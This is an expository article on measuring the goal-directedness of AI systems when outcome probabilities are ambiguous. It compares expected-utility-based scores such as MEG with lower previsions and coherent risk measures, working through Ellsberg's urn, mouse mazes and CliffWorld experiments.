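# Measuring goal-directedness under ambiguity with coherent risk measures and lower previsions

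## Goal-directedness, expected utility and unknown probabilities

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some goal. A chess program shows a good deal of it and a falling stone shows none. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long explained the behaviour of people and animals by attributing goals to them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently tried to quantify goal-directedness, largely because many serious worries about AI concern systems that competently pursue a wrong goal.

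Most measures of goal-directedness rest on expected utility. Utility measures how well an outcome serves the goal, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Computing it requires a probability for every outcome, and these are often unknown. Decision theorists and financial mathematicians have developed substitutes for the average that need only partial knowledge of the probabilities. The simplest is the lower prevision, the smallest expected utility over a set of candidate distributions. Coherent and convex risk measures, which come from the study of financial losses, are closely related. Replacing the expectation with one of these changes which behaviour counts as pursuing the goal, and sometimes reverses the conclusion.

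### Reading a goal off behaviour

A behavioural score starts from a system's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The measurer either knows the policy or estimates it from a record of the system's actions, then proposes a goal, writes it as a utility function, and compares the policy with how something pursuing that goal would act. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that function predicts its behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that attributing mental states to a system is legitimate when it helps to predict the system. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is zero for a system that acts at random.

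Other researchers compare behaviour directly with the best possible policy. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side towards a goal square, and measured the fraction of its moves that a perfect route-finder would also have made. The fraction fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers also warn that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it lacks the goal.

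Scoring is much easier than usual in Arghal and her colleagues' grids because the model sees the whole grid and every move has one certain result, so the best move doesn't depend on probabilities. They chose full visibility so that the model wouldn't need to hold and update beliefs about hidden facts. Outside such grids, the best move generally does depend on beliefs, and scoring it requires assuming what those beliefs are.

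*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, treats goal-directed behaviour as one dimension of an AI agent and intentionality as one component of that behaviour. Chiappetta and Mahari propose a test for intentionality with graded levels that serve as governance thresholds. On the subscale for purpose, level 0 means purely reactive behaviour and level 2 means that the system keeps its goals within a single context or over a short horizon. A regulator who attaches duties to a level needs to know how much the grade depends on a guessed probability.

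### Why expected utility, and where it runs out

When an action can turn out well or badly, a measurer can't say what something with a given goal would do without first specifying how to weigh the good result against the bad one. Expected utility is the standard way to do this, and two theorems support it. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles with known odds obey a few consistency axioms ranks those gambles by expected utility. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1954 to gambles with unstated odds. He showed that anyone whose preferences obey his postulates chooses as though maximising expected utility under a probability distribution that those preferences uniquely determine. This is very convenient for a measurer, because any agent that is consistent in Savage's sense has such a distribution, whether or not it could report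 one, and the measurer only has to find it.

Measures of goal-directedness build on expected utility. MEG uses it to define each level of competence at which an agent might pursue its goal. MacDermott and colleagues introduce the measure with the example of a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it or away. The probability of one-half is given in the example, so nobody has to justify it.

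In applications somebody has to supply the probabilities, and the record may be too short to establish a frequency, or the conditions that produced it may have changed. The usual remedy is to put probabilities on several models of the environment and update them as evidence arrives, but the strongest guarantees for that procedure assume that one of the models is true. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, stress the deeper difficulty that no workable list of models is likely to include the true one. An agent in the open world shares it with people, institutions and other machines at least as complicated as itself, some of which anticipate what it will do. An agent that updates on a list without the true model can end up confidently wrong.

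An evaluator can always guess a number for an unknown probability, but the goal-directedness score then depends on that guess. Two evaluators with the same recordings and different guesses will publish different scores that look equally precise, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone that the guesses caused the difference.

### Ellsberg's urn

The classic case against the view that an unknown probability is still a probability, and that a best guess is good enough for any purpose, comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered a choice between a prize if the marble drawn is red and the same prize if it is blue, many people choose red. Offered a choice between a prize if the marble is not blue and the same prize if it is not red, many of the same people choose "not red".

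No probabilities fit both choices. If r, b and y are the chances of the three colours, preferring red to blue requires r > b. Preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r. The contradiction holds for every value of b, so a better guess of b would not remove it.

The two favoured bets both have known odds, one third for red and two thirds for "not red". The odds of the other two depend on the hidden mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect risky if its outcomes have known probabilities and ambiguous if the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Ambiguity is therefore uncertainty about which probabilities are right, on top of ordinary chance. For example, rolling a die that may be biased involves both, whereas rolling a die known to be fair involves only chance.

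Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such choices are "deliberate and orderly" and follow a simple rule. He wrote that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, though they do not actually expect the worst. He tried the bets on prominent economists and statisticians, and some of them, including Savage himself, violated Savage's postulates and stood by their choices.

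Ellsberg's conclusion is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the pattern is robust in many experiments, but that some later ones found it rarer than people had assumed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute it to suspicion that whoever offers a bet on a hidden mix may have arranged the mix. On their account, a person with precise probabilities who allows for that will choose as Ellsberg's subjects did. If they are right, the choices are consistent with expected utility, and the measurer's mistake is to leave an opponent out of the description of the situation. This matters for scoring AI systems because other people and programs often do set the odds.

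### Credal sets and previsions

If one distribution claims too much, the natural step is to keep all the distributions that the evidence allows. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that someone treats as admissible. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every weighted average of its members. Convexity costs little: as Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, points out, filling in the averages leaves the smallest and largest expected values unchanged. For the urn, the credal set K contains every distribution that gives red one third and divides the remaining two thirds between blue and yellow:

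K = { (r, b, y) : r = 1/3, b + y = 2/3, b ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 }

For an uncertain utility X, each distribution P in K yields an expected utility E_P[X]. The lower prevision of X is the smallest of these values and the upper prevision is the largest:

L(X) = min { E_P[X] : P in K }

U(X) = max { E_P[X] : P in K }

With a prize worth 1, the bet on red has a lower prevision of 1/3 and the bet on blue has 0, because the urn may contain no blue marbles. The bet on "not red" has 2/3 and the bet on "not blue" has 1/3, because the urn may contain no yellow marbles. Ranking the bets by lower prevision reproduces both of the common preferences.

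Miranda, following the statistician Peter Walley, also interprets these quantities as prices. The lower prevision is the most a person would pay for a gamble (strictly, the limit of the acceptable prices), and the upper prevision is the least for which the person would sell it. In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant draws a ball that pays 10,000 euros if green, 5,000 if red and nothing if black. If the contestant is told that the urn holds five green balls, four red and one black, the gamble has a single fair price of 7,000 euros. If the contestant is told only that there are no black balls, a cautious contestant would pay up to 5,000 euros and would not sell for less than 10,000. The gap between the two prices measures what the contestant does not know about the odds. It is zero when K contains only one distribution, which is the special case of expected utility.

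### A mouse that cannot see the cheese

A small change to the mouse example shows how the difficulty arises for goal-directedness. The cheese is on the left with probability p, and no one can justify a more precise claim about p than that it lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The mouse cannot see or smell where the cheese is. It can go left or right, which gives a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise, or it can stay and take a crumb for a certain utility of 0.4. These utilities already include any ordinary dislike of gambling.

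| Action | Expected utility at p = 0.3 | at p = 0.55 | at p = 0.8 | Lower prevision | Upper prevision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Go right | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Take the crumb | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At the midpoint, p = 0.55, going left ranks first and the crumb ranks last. Under lower prevision, the crumb ranks first and going right ranks last. The ranking changes because lower prevision evaluates each direction at its own worst value of p, which is 0.3 for going left and 0.8 for going right.

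No value of p, inside the interval or outside it, makes the crumb the best action, because the better of the two directions is always worth at least 0.5. A measurer who scores the crumb-taking mouse by expected utility will find that it passed up a better option under every distribution, and may well conclude that it does not care much about cheese. One who scores it by lower prevision will find that it made the best choice of the three. The crumb's advantage under lower prevision also depends on how little is known about p. If the evidence narrowed p to between 0.45 and 0.65, going left would guarantee an expected value of at least 0.45, and lower prevision would rank it first again.

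The crumb is the best choice only among the three plain actions, which matters for any score that covers all policies, including mixed ones. If the mouse could toss a fair coin and go left on heads and right on tails, it would find the cheese with probability one half whatever p is. Its expected utility would then be 0.5, more than the crumb gives. Howard Raiffa used a coin toss in a similar way for the urn bets in 1961.

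### Whose ambiguity?

We have not yet specified whose uncertainty the interval from 0.3 to 0.8 represents. It matters a great deal whether the measurer doesn't know the probability, or the mouse doesn't know it and acts accordingly.

Suppose that a laboratory has hidden the cheese on the left 70% of the time for months and that the mouse has learned this. An evaluator who has only a few records can narrow p only to the interval. The mouse goes left, which maximises expected utility at p = 0.7. Only the evaluator faces ambiguity about p. The evaluator should therefore compute a score for each admissible p and report the range, since going left is the best action when p is above one half and a mistake when it is below. It would be wrong to model this mouse as a maximiser of lower prevision. That model predicts that the mouse takes the crumb, so the mouse would score lower for using knowledge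 that the evaluator lacks.

The positions can also be reversed, so that the evaluator hides the cheese and knows that p is 0.7, while the mouse is new to the maze and has only vague evidence about it. The mouse takes the crumb, which loses 0.3 units of expected utility at the true p. Here the lower prevision belongs in the model of the mouse, because the evaluator is testing whether the mouse wants cheese and guards against the worst admissible p. That test requires the mouse's own credal set, and the evaluator's precise knowledge of the maze does not help to determine it.

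The two situations are easy to confuse because they share a formula. Miranda notes that a lower prevision can always be read as the result of a true but imperfectly known distribution. That reading exactly describes the evaluator in the first maze, but it can fail to describe an agent. The philosopher Katie Steele gave the reason in discussing the urn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats it. If a person really had one distribution and merely could not introspect it perfectly, some distribution in the set would account for the person's rational choices, but none accounts for Ellsberg's pattern. Similarly, the mouse's going left or going right would maximise expected utility for some value of p, but taking the crumb would not do so for any. The evaluator's ignorance of p therefore cannot explain that choice, and the explanation has to lie with the mouse or with the utility that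 the evaluator ascribed to it.

The hypothesis that an agent acts on ambiguity is reasonable. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a counterpart to Savage's theorem with weaker axioms. They showed that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank options by minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent among all options, its preferences determine that set uniquely. In principle, an evaluator could therefore recover an agent's credal set from its choices, but this would take many more choices than one run through a maze provides.

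Aryal and colleagues have implemented such an agent for simple decision problems. It averages over its hypotheses when it has grounds for weighting them, and otherwise values each policy by its expected utility under the hypothesis that is worst for that policy. With the hypotheses p = 0.3 and p = 0.8, averaging with equal weights gives p = 0.55, and the agent goes left. Using the worst case instead gives the lower previsions in the table, and of the three plain actions the agent takes the crumb, even though its goal and evidence are the same.

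The evaluator is usually unsure both of the environment and of what the agent believes about it. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Bellot and co-authors that gaps between an agent's internal model and its environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that a goal-directedness score indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system, and so cannot be an objective measure. The crumb-taking mouse supports the first part of this claim, since its score depends on whether the model contains one distribution or a set. But the conclusion that the score cannot be objective seems too strong. A mouse that wants cheese and is guarding against a bad p should behave differently from a mouse with no interest in cheese once it learns more about p, and an experimenter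 can arrange for it to learn.

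## Choosing the goal-directedness measure to start from

Before replacing the expectation in a goal-directedness score, an evaluator has to know where it appears, which differs between measures. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, and expected utility is central to it. Optimization power, an older idea, measures how unlikely it is that chance would produce a result as good as the system's, and its basic form doesn't use expected utility. Goal-directed intelligence, proposed by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, measures how complicated a policy must be to do as well as the system.

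### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues compare behaviour with policies at every attainable level of expected utility, not only with the optimal policy, because a system can pursue a goal badly. For each level, they choose the most random policy, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π(d | s), where π(d | s) is the probability of action d in situation s. Choosing this policy fixes how competent the agent is and assumes nothing else about how it behaves. These policies form the maximum entropy policy set.

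The score measures how well the best member of the set predicts the observed policy π. For a single decision with n available actions and a utility X, it is

MEG(π, X) = max over π′ of E_π[ log π′(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

S is the situation the agent sees, D is the action it takes, and π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policy set. The first logarithm is close to zero when π′ gives a high probability to the action the agent took, and very negative when it gives a low one. The second is the value the first would have if π′ chose uniformly at random. When there are several decisions, the measure sums the differences. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

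Searching the whole set sounds laborious, but for a single decision its members all have the same form, known as a Boltzmann policy:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[X | d, s]) / Z_β(s)

where Z_β(s) is the sum of exp(β·E[X | d′, s]) over all the actions d′. Only the number β varies. At β = 0 the policy is uniformly random, at large positive β it nearly always takes the best action, and at negative β it favours bad ones.

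A mouse sees the cheese and approaches it with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The Boltzmann policy approaches with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing uniformly gives log(1/2) = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always approached would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

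The first mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. MacDermott and colleagues define the subscript on the best-fitting policy as the expected utility, but for this mouse they write 0.8, which is the probability of approaching. The slip doesn't affect the score.

MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties that make the score usable:

- Multiplying the utility by any non-zero number, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.
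- The score is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log n over the decisions. A policy reaches that ceiling if it is the only optimal one.
- An agent that cannot affect the utility scores zero.

The first property matters because utilities have no natural unit. An evaluator who set β = 1 would give the always-approaching mouse a predictive accuracy of −0.13 for the original utility and −0.018 for the same utility doubled. The mouse would appear more goal-directed, although only the units had changed.

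β can also be negative, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 too, because a Boltzmann policy with β = −log 2 predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either. They suggest that anyone who wants avoidance to count as negative can give the score a minus sign whenever the policy does worse than random.

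### Where the expectations are in MEG

A little algebra makes the expectations easier to see. The logarithm of the Boltzmann policy is β·E[X | d, s] − log Z_β(s). Substituting this into the definition and averaging over what the agent does gives

MEG(π, X) = log n + max over β of { β·E_π[X] − E[log Z_β(S)] }

For the mouse, this is 0.69 + 0.69 × 0.6 − log 2.5, which again comes to 0.19.

Two of the expectations here are averages of utility. E_π[X] is the value of the whole policy, and E[X | d, s], inside Z_β, is the value of one action in one situation. A replacement for expected utility would go in these two places. The remaining expectation, E[log Z_β(S)], and the entropy in the definition of the policy set both average over the situations the agent meets. The frequency of each situation may also be ambiguous, so these averages may need replacing too.

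The algebra also assumes that a policy's value is the average of its actions' values. This is true for expected utility but not, in general, for lower previsions. In the maze where the mouse couldn't see the cheese, the coin toss had a higher lower prevision than either direction, so adapting MEG takes more than substituting a lower prevision for expected utility in the formula.

The rewritten formula also shows that the measure depends on the policy only through its expected utility. If the cheese is on each side half the time, a mouse that always goes left finds it as often as a mouse that moves at random, so both score zero. The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the hypothesis that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its moves.

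The best β is easy to find for the same reason. The slope of the expression in braces is the observed policy's expected utility minus the Boltzmann policy's, so an algorithm can adjust β until the two expected utilities match. For sequences of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues compute the value of each action backwards from the last step, which requires taking an expectation over the next state at every step.

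When the goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score over a class of utility functions, for instance those that depend on where the mouse ends up. If an agent can influence next week's state only through tomorrow's, it scores at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's, so an evaluator needn't wait a week for evidence. The proof assigns each possible state tomorrow the expected utility it leads to next week. If the probabilities linking tomorrow's state to next week's are ambiguous, a state no longer has a single expected utility, and the proof no longer works as it stands.

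### MEG on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row in between. Wind carries the agent one square further up than it intended with probability 0.3 at each move. The goal square gives a reward of +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They computed one score for this reward function and another for the best-fitting utility function they could find with a small neural network.

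In one experiment, the agent chose a fraction ε of its moves at random and otherwise took the best action. The goal-directedness scores fell as ε rose, because no goal predicts random moves. The score for the true reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5, and less than 0.01 from ε = 0.7 upwards. The score for the fitted utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 to about 0.1 over the same range.

The other experiment kept the agent optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal.

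| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward roughly halves, though it rises slightly at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain the drop by noting that many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weak evidence of trying. The fitted score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares predicts its moves better than the goal it was optimising.

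In the first row of the table, the fitted score is lower than the score for the true reward. The fitted score is meant to be a maximum over many utility functions, so it should be at least as high if the network can represent the true reward. The search probably got stuck. When the utility function is a neural network, the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound on the maximum.

Every number in these experiments also depends on the wind probability of 0.3, which the experimenters chose. MacDermott and colleagues list the need for access to the environment as one of MEG's limitations, because computing MEG requires running different policies and observing what happens, and a record of past behaviour is not enough. Ambiguity worsens this limitation the most, since an evaluator with such access could usually have estimated the probabilities.

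They also list other limitations. Computing the score may be infeasible for large problems. The score depends heavily on which variables the evaluator considers. If the utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the evaluator leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score can be misleadingly low. And the score applies only to the conditions under which the behaviour occurred. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

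The Boltzmann form assumes that the worse a mistake is, the less often the agent makes it. Arghal and colleagues doubt that assumptions of this kind hold for agents built on language models. Their grid experiments give some support to this doubt, since the agent's attraction to the useless key looks more like a specific distraction than like noise.

### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that requires much less information. The evaluator needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a baseline probability for each, meaning its probability if nothing were steering towards it. The optimization power of an outcome x is then

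OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P₀ is the baseline. If all outcomes are equally likely under the baseline, the probability is just the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20.

This formula contains no expected utility for a lower prevision to replace, but the baseline can still be ambiguous. If the evidence places the baseline chance of such a good result between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 8, the score could be anything from 3 to 10 bits. The baseline is also hard to define, because the evaluator has to imagine the world without the agent's influence but otherwise unchanged. For a driver on the way to the airport, the baseline might be random turns at every junction, even though no one expects a driver to turn at random.

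When actions have uncertain results, the measure involves expectations. One option is to average the bits over an action's possible outcomes, but this can reverse the order of preference. Suppose that three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and equal baseline probabilities. Getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.58 bits. A fair gamble between the worst and best outcomes scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3. For cases with a known utility function, Yudkowsky suggested instead measuring how improbably high a plan's expected utility is compared with that of all possible plans. This version uses expected utility only to rank the plans.

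*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that a definition based on ordering alone, which ignores the sizes of the utilities, is quite limiting. A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised a different difficulty, which also affects significance tests in statistics. If any real optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. This is less of a problem for MEG, because it compares how well a goal-directed policy and a random one predict what the system did.

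Yudkowsky saw that the ordering needs justifying. If thirty coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, someone could always claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. He answered that attributing a goal is worthwhile only if stating the goal and the mind's power shortens the total description of what happens.

### Kosoy's price on contrived goals

Kosoy's measure turns that answer into a definition. We can make any policy look optimal by inventing a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does, or by attributing to the agent a belief that any other behaviour leads to disaster. Kosoy's measure allows both but penalizes them.

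Let C be a measure of complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies something. Let ζ be the agent's prior, which is its initial probability distribution over environments, and let ζ₀ be a standard prior that favours simple environments. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility X such that every policy π′ with an expected utility at least as high as that of π satisfies

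C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(X) + g

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far the attributed prior departs from the standard one. In words, any policy that does as well as the agent must be more complex than the goal and the beliefs together, by a margin of g.

The policy π does as well as itself, so g can't exceed C(π) − C(X) − D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ). This bound defeats the tricks. A utility function that rewards only copying π has to contain a description of π, so C(X) is about as large as C(π) and g is about zero at best. A prior full of imaginary disasters makes D large, which also lowers the bound. Suppose, by contrast, that a game's rules and winning condition take 150 bits to describe, and the shortest program that plays as well as the agent takes 10,000. Then g is at least 9,850. Making the agent's program needlessly long doesn't raise g, because a shorter policy that plays as well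 sets the limit.

Kosoy at first concluded that program length alone could not work and added penalties for computing time and memory, but she later found that a version with length alone is also well defined. The objection to using length alone is that "Do whatever is best for this goal under this prior" looks like a complete description of an optimal policy, and it is barely longer than the goal and the prior. However, the standard prior covers every computable environment and is not itself computable, so there may be no program that can carry out the instruction. In the version with penalties, a high g means that finding good actions is much harder than stating what counts as good.

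The measure is mostly of theoretical use, because program length in this sense is uncomputable and showing that g is high requires ruling out every simpler policy that does as well as the agent. Showing that a particular goal and prior don't support a high g is easier, since it takes only one simple policy that does as well. The choice of programming language changes the score by at most a constant, which Kosoy counts as an advantage over Legg–Hutter intelligence, which averages performance across environments.

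Expected utility enters the definition only in the comparison between π′ and π. Kosoy points out that, for a fixed goal and prior, g is essentially optimization power with policies in place of outcomes and 2^−C as the baseline, so that simple policies count as likely to arise by chance. She also remarked that assuming an environment with finitely many states, which may seem restrictive, is quite reasonable in a "quasi-Bayesian" setting, where models of the environment are not meant to be complete, but she left the details for another occasion. She therefore already had incomplete models in mind for this measure, and with an incomplete model the comparison between π′ and π can no longer use a single expected utility.

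### Is the score about the system or the observer?

All of these measures require some input from the evaluator, and critics conclude that the result partly reflects the evaluator. Rajcic and Søgaard make this objection to MEG by asking whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. For example, in CliffWorld with four goal squares, the same behaviour scored 18.9 for the agent's actual reward and 35.4 for a narrower goal.

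In another of their variations, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so trying to reach it looks the same as wandering about. MEG gives every policy a score of zero here, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that this makes all behaviours equally goal-directed rather than not goal-directed at all. The objection seems weak, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and the mouse's behaviour can't provide evidence when it makes no difference to the outcome. Two mice competing for the cheese are a harder case, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the diagrams behind MEG don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

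McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every system behaves optimally for some combination of goal and beliefs, though the combination may be trivial, and usually many combinations fit. They regard this as a strength, although it might seem to settle the matter in the critics' favour. Following Dennett, they treat attributing goals as an observer's choice, and they see no reason why there should be only one way to make it.

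Defenders of MEG can accept most of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Two evaluators who agree on the utility function, variables and probabilities will compute the same number, and they can debate those inputs openly. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in appropriate settings.

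The reply is adequate if the question is how well a given goal predicts behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the system has that goal rather than a similar one. Ambiguity makes this problem worse because the evaluator must also choose a credal set, and choosing it after seeing the behaviour can make more policies look sensible. Kosoy's measure penalises contrived beliefs, but MEG doesn't, so an evaluator using MEG should fix the credal set before seeing the behaviour.

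### Rankings and magnitudes

Suppose an agent always takes the second best of three actions, and each action has a deterministic outcome. If the utilities are 0, 5 and 10, the agent's MEG is zero, because acting at random would also earn 5 on average. If they are 0, 9 and 10, its MEG is 0.23 nats out of a possible 1.10. If they are 0, 1 and 10, its MEG is again 0.23 nats, but the best-fitting β is now negative and the agent appears to be avoiding the goal. The actions are ranked in the same order in all three cases, so the agent's optimization power stays at 0.58 bits.

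A functional, such as expectation or lower prevision, is a rule that turns an uncertain utility into a single number. Replacing one functional with another can change the order of the policies or only the distances between their values. The effect of either change depends on the goal-directedness measure.

| Measure | Where expected utility enters | What a new functional can change |
|---|---|---|
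| MEG | Value of each action and of the whole policy | The score, through the order or the distances |
| Optimization power of an outcome | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Optimization power of a plan | Ordering of plans | The score, if the order changes |
| Goal-directed intelligence | Comparison with other policies | The score, if the order changes |

MEG doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility, so a new functional that only rescaled or shifted all values uniformly would not change it. Any other change to the values can. In the maze with the hidden cheese, lower prevision changed the order of the values, so it can also affect Kosoy's measure and the optimization power of plans.

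MEG is the natural place to start for an evaluator who can run the system and name a candidate goal. It is the only one of these measures with an algorithm and experimental results behind it, and its score reflects degrees of competence. However, it is also the measure most easily disturbed by a change of functional. An easy precaution is to compute, alongside MEG, the share of possible policies that do at least as well as the observed one. If MEG changes under the new functional but the share does not, the agent's rank among the alternatives has not changed, and the change in MEG comes from the distances between the policies' values.

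## Choosing the functional that replaces expectation

An evaluator who stops using a single distribution needs another functional to replace expectation. Most candidates come from two fields, whose researchers arrived at the same class of functionals. Financial mathematicians wanted to know how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position, and statisticians who study imprecise probabilities wanted to know when a set of betting prices makes sense.

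### Two lists of axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) calls a measure of financial risk coherent if it has four properties that the paper argues such a measure should have. The risk ρ(X) is the amount of money someone would have to add to an uncertain payoff X to make it acceptable, so higher values are worse. A goal-directedness score needs the opposite convention, which L(X) = −ρ(X) provides. Walley's theory of lower previsions starts from three axioms for L. In the table, c is any constant and λ is any positive number.

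| Property | For the risk ρ | For the value L | Financial list | Walley's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity: X is never above Y | ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y) | L(X) ≤ L(Y) | Axiom | Follows |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c | L(X + c) = L(X) + c | Axiom | Follows |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λX) = λρ(X) | L(λX) = λL(X) | Axiom | Axiom |
| Subadditivity of ρ, superadditivity of L | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y) | Axiom | Axiom |
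| Accepting sure gains | ρ(X) ≤ −min X | L(X) ≥ min X | Follows | Axiom |

Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, proved that the two lists are equivalent if the payoffs form a linear space, which means that sums and multiples of payoffs are also included. The only condition in Walley's list that is missing from the financial list is the acceptance of sure gains, L(X) ≥ min X, and it follows from the financial conditions. X is never below its minimum, so monotonicity gives L(X) ≥ L(min X). Positive homogeneity gives L(0) = 0, and translation invariance then gives L(min X) = min X.

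In the other direction, superadditivity and the acceptance of sure gains together give L(X + c) ≥ L(X) + c. Applying the same inequality to X + c and −c gives L(X) ≥ L(X + c) − c, so L(X + c) = L(X) + c, which is translation invariance. Monotonicity also follows, because if Y is never below X, then Y − X is never negative and L(Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y − X) ≥ L(X).

The signs are easy to get wrong when moving between the two literatures. If we ignore interest on money, Pelessoni and Vicig's version of the result is ρ(X) = U(−X), where U is the upper prevision. This is equivalent to ρ(X) = −L(X), where L is the lower prevision, because U(−X) = −L(X).

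Walley's axioms rest on an argument about prices. Miranda illustrates it by offering the game-show contestant a second prize on the same draw, worth 9,000 euros if the ball is black, 5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is green. A contestant who pays 5,000 euros for the original prize and 5,500 for the new one has spent 10,500 euros on prizes that never total more than 10,000. A set of prices avoids sure loss if no combination of them guarantees a loss like this. Coherence is a stricter condition. Suppose the contestant would pay 5,000 euros for the original prize but would not sell the new one for less than 6,000. These prices avoid sure loss but are incoherent. Selling the new prize for 5,000 euros never turns out worse than buying the original for 5,000, so a contestant willing to buy the original at that price should also be willing to sell the new one at it.

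The same reasoning gives lower bounds for payoffs that nobody has priced yet. Suppose the contestant would pay 4,000 euros for the new prize, and a third prize gives 2,000 for green, 3,000 for red and 4,000 for black. Coherence then implies a price of at least 2,800 for the third prize. Buying a fifth of the new prize for 800 euros changes the contestant's wealth by −800 for green, +200 for red or +1,000 for black, and the third prize is worth at least 2,800 more than that change for every color. An evaluator who has lower previsions for a few policies can therefore bound the values of others without writing down any distribution.

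A functional can satisfy all the axioms on a short list of policies and still be incoherent, because such a list is not a linear space. Pelessoni and Vicig therefore define coherence for arbitrary lists in terms of bets, as Walley does. In practice, it is easier to guarantee coherence by computing every value from the same set of distributions.

### Why a coherent functional is a minimum of expectations

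The lower envelope theorem justifies this shortcut. A functional L is coherent if and only if it is the lower prevision for some set K of distributions. Miranda adds that each coherent functional defined on all payoffs corresponds to exactly one closed convex set K.

One half of the theorem is easy to check. An expectation is never below the smallest payoff and scales with the payoff, so the minimum expectation has both properties too. It is also superadditive, because the minimum for X + Y uses a single distribution, whereas the separate minima for X and Y can each use a different worst distribution.

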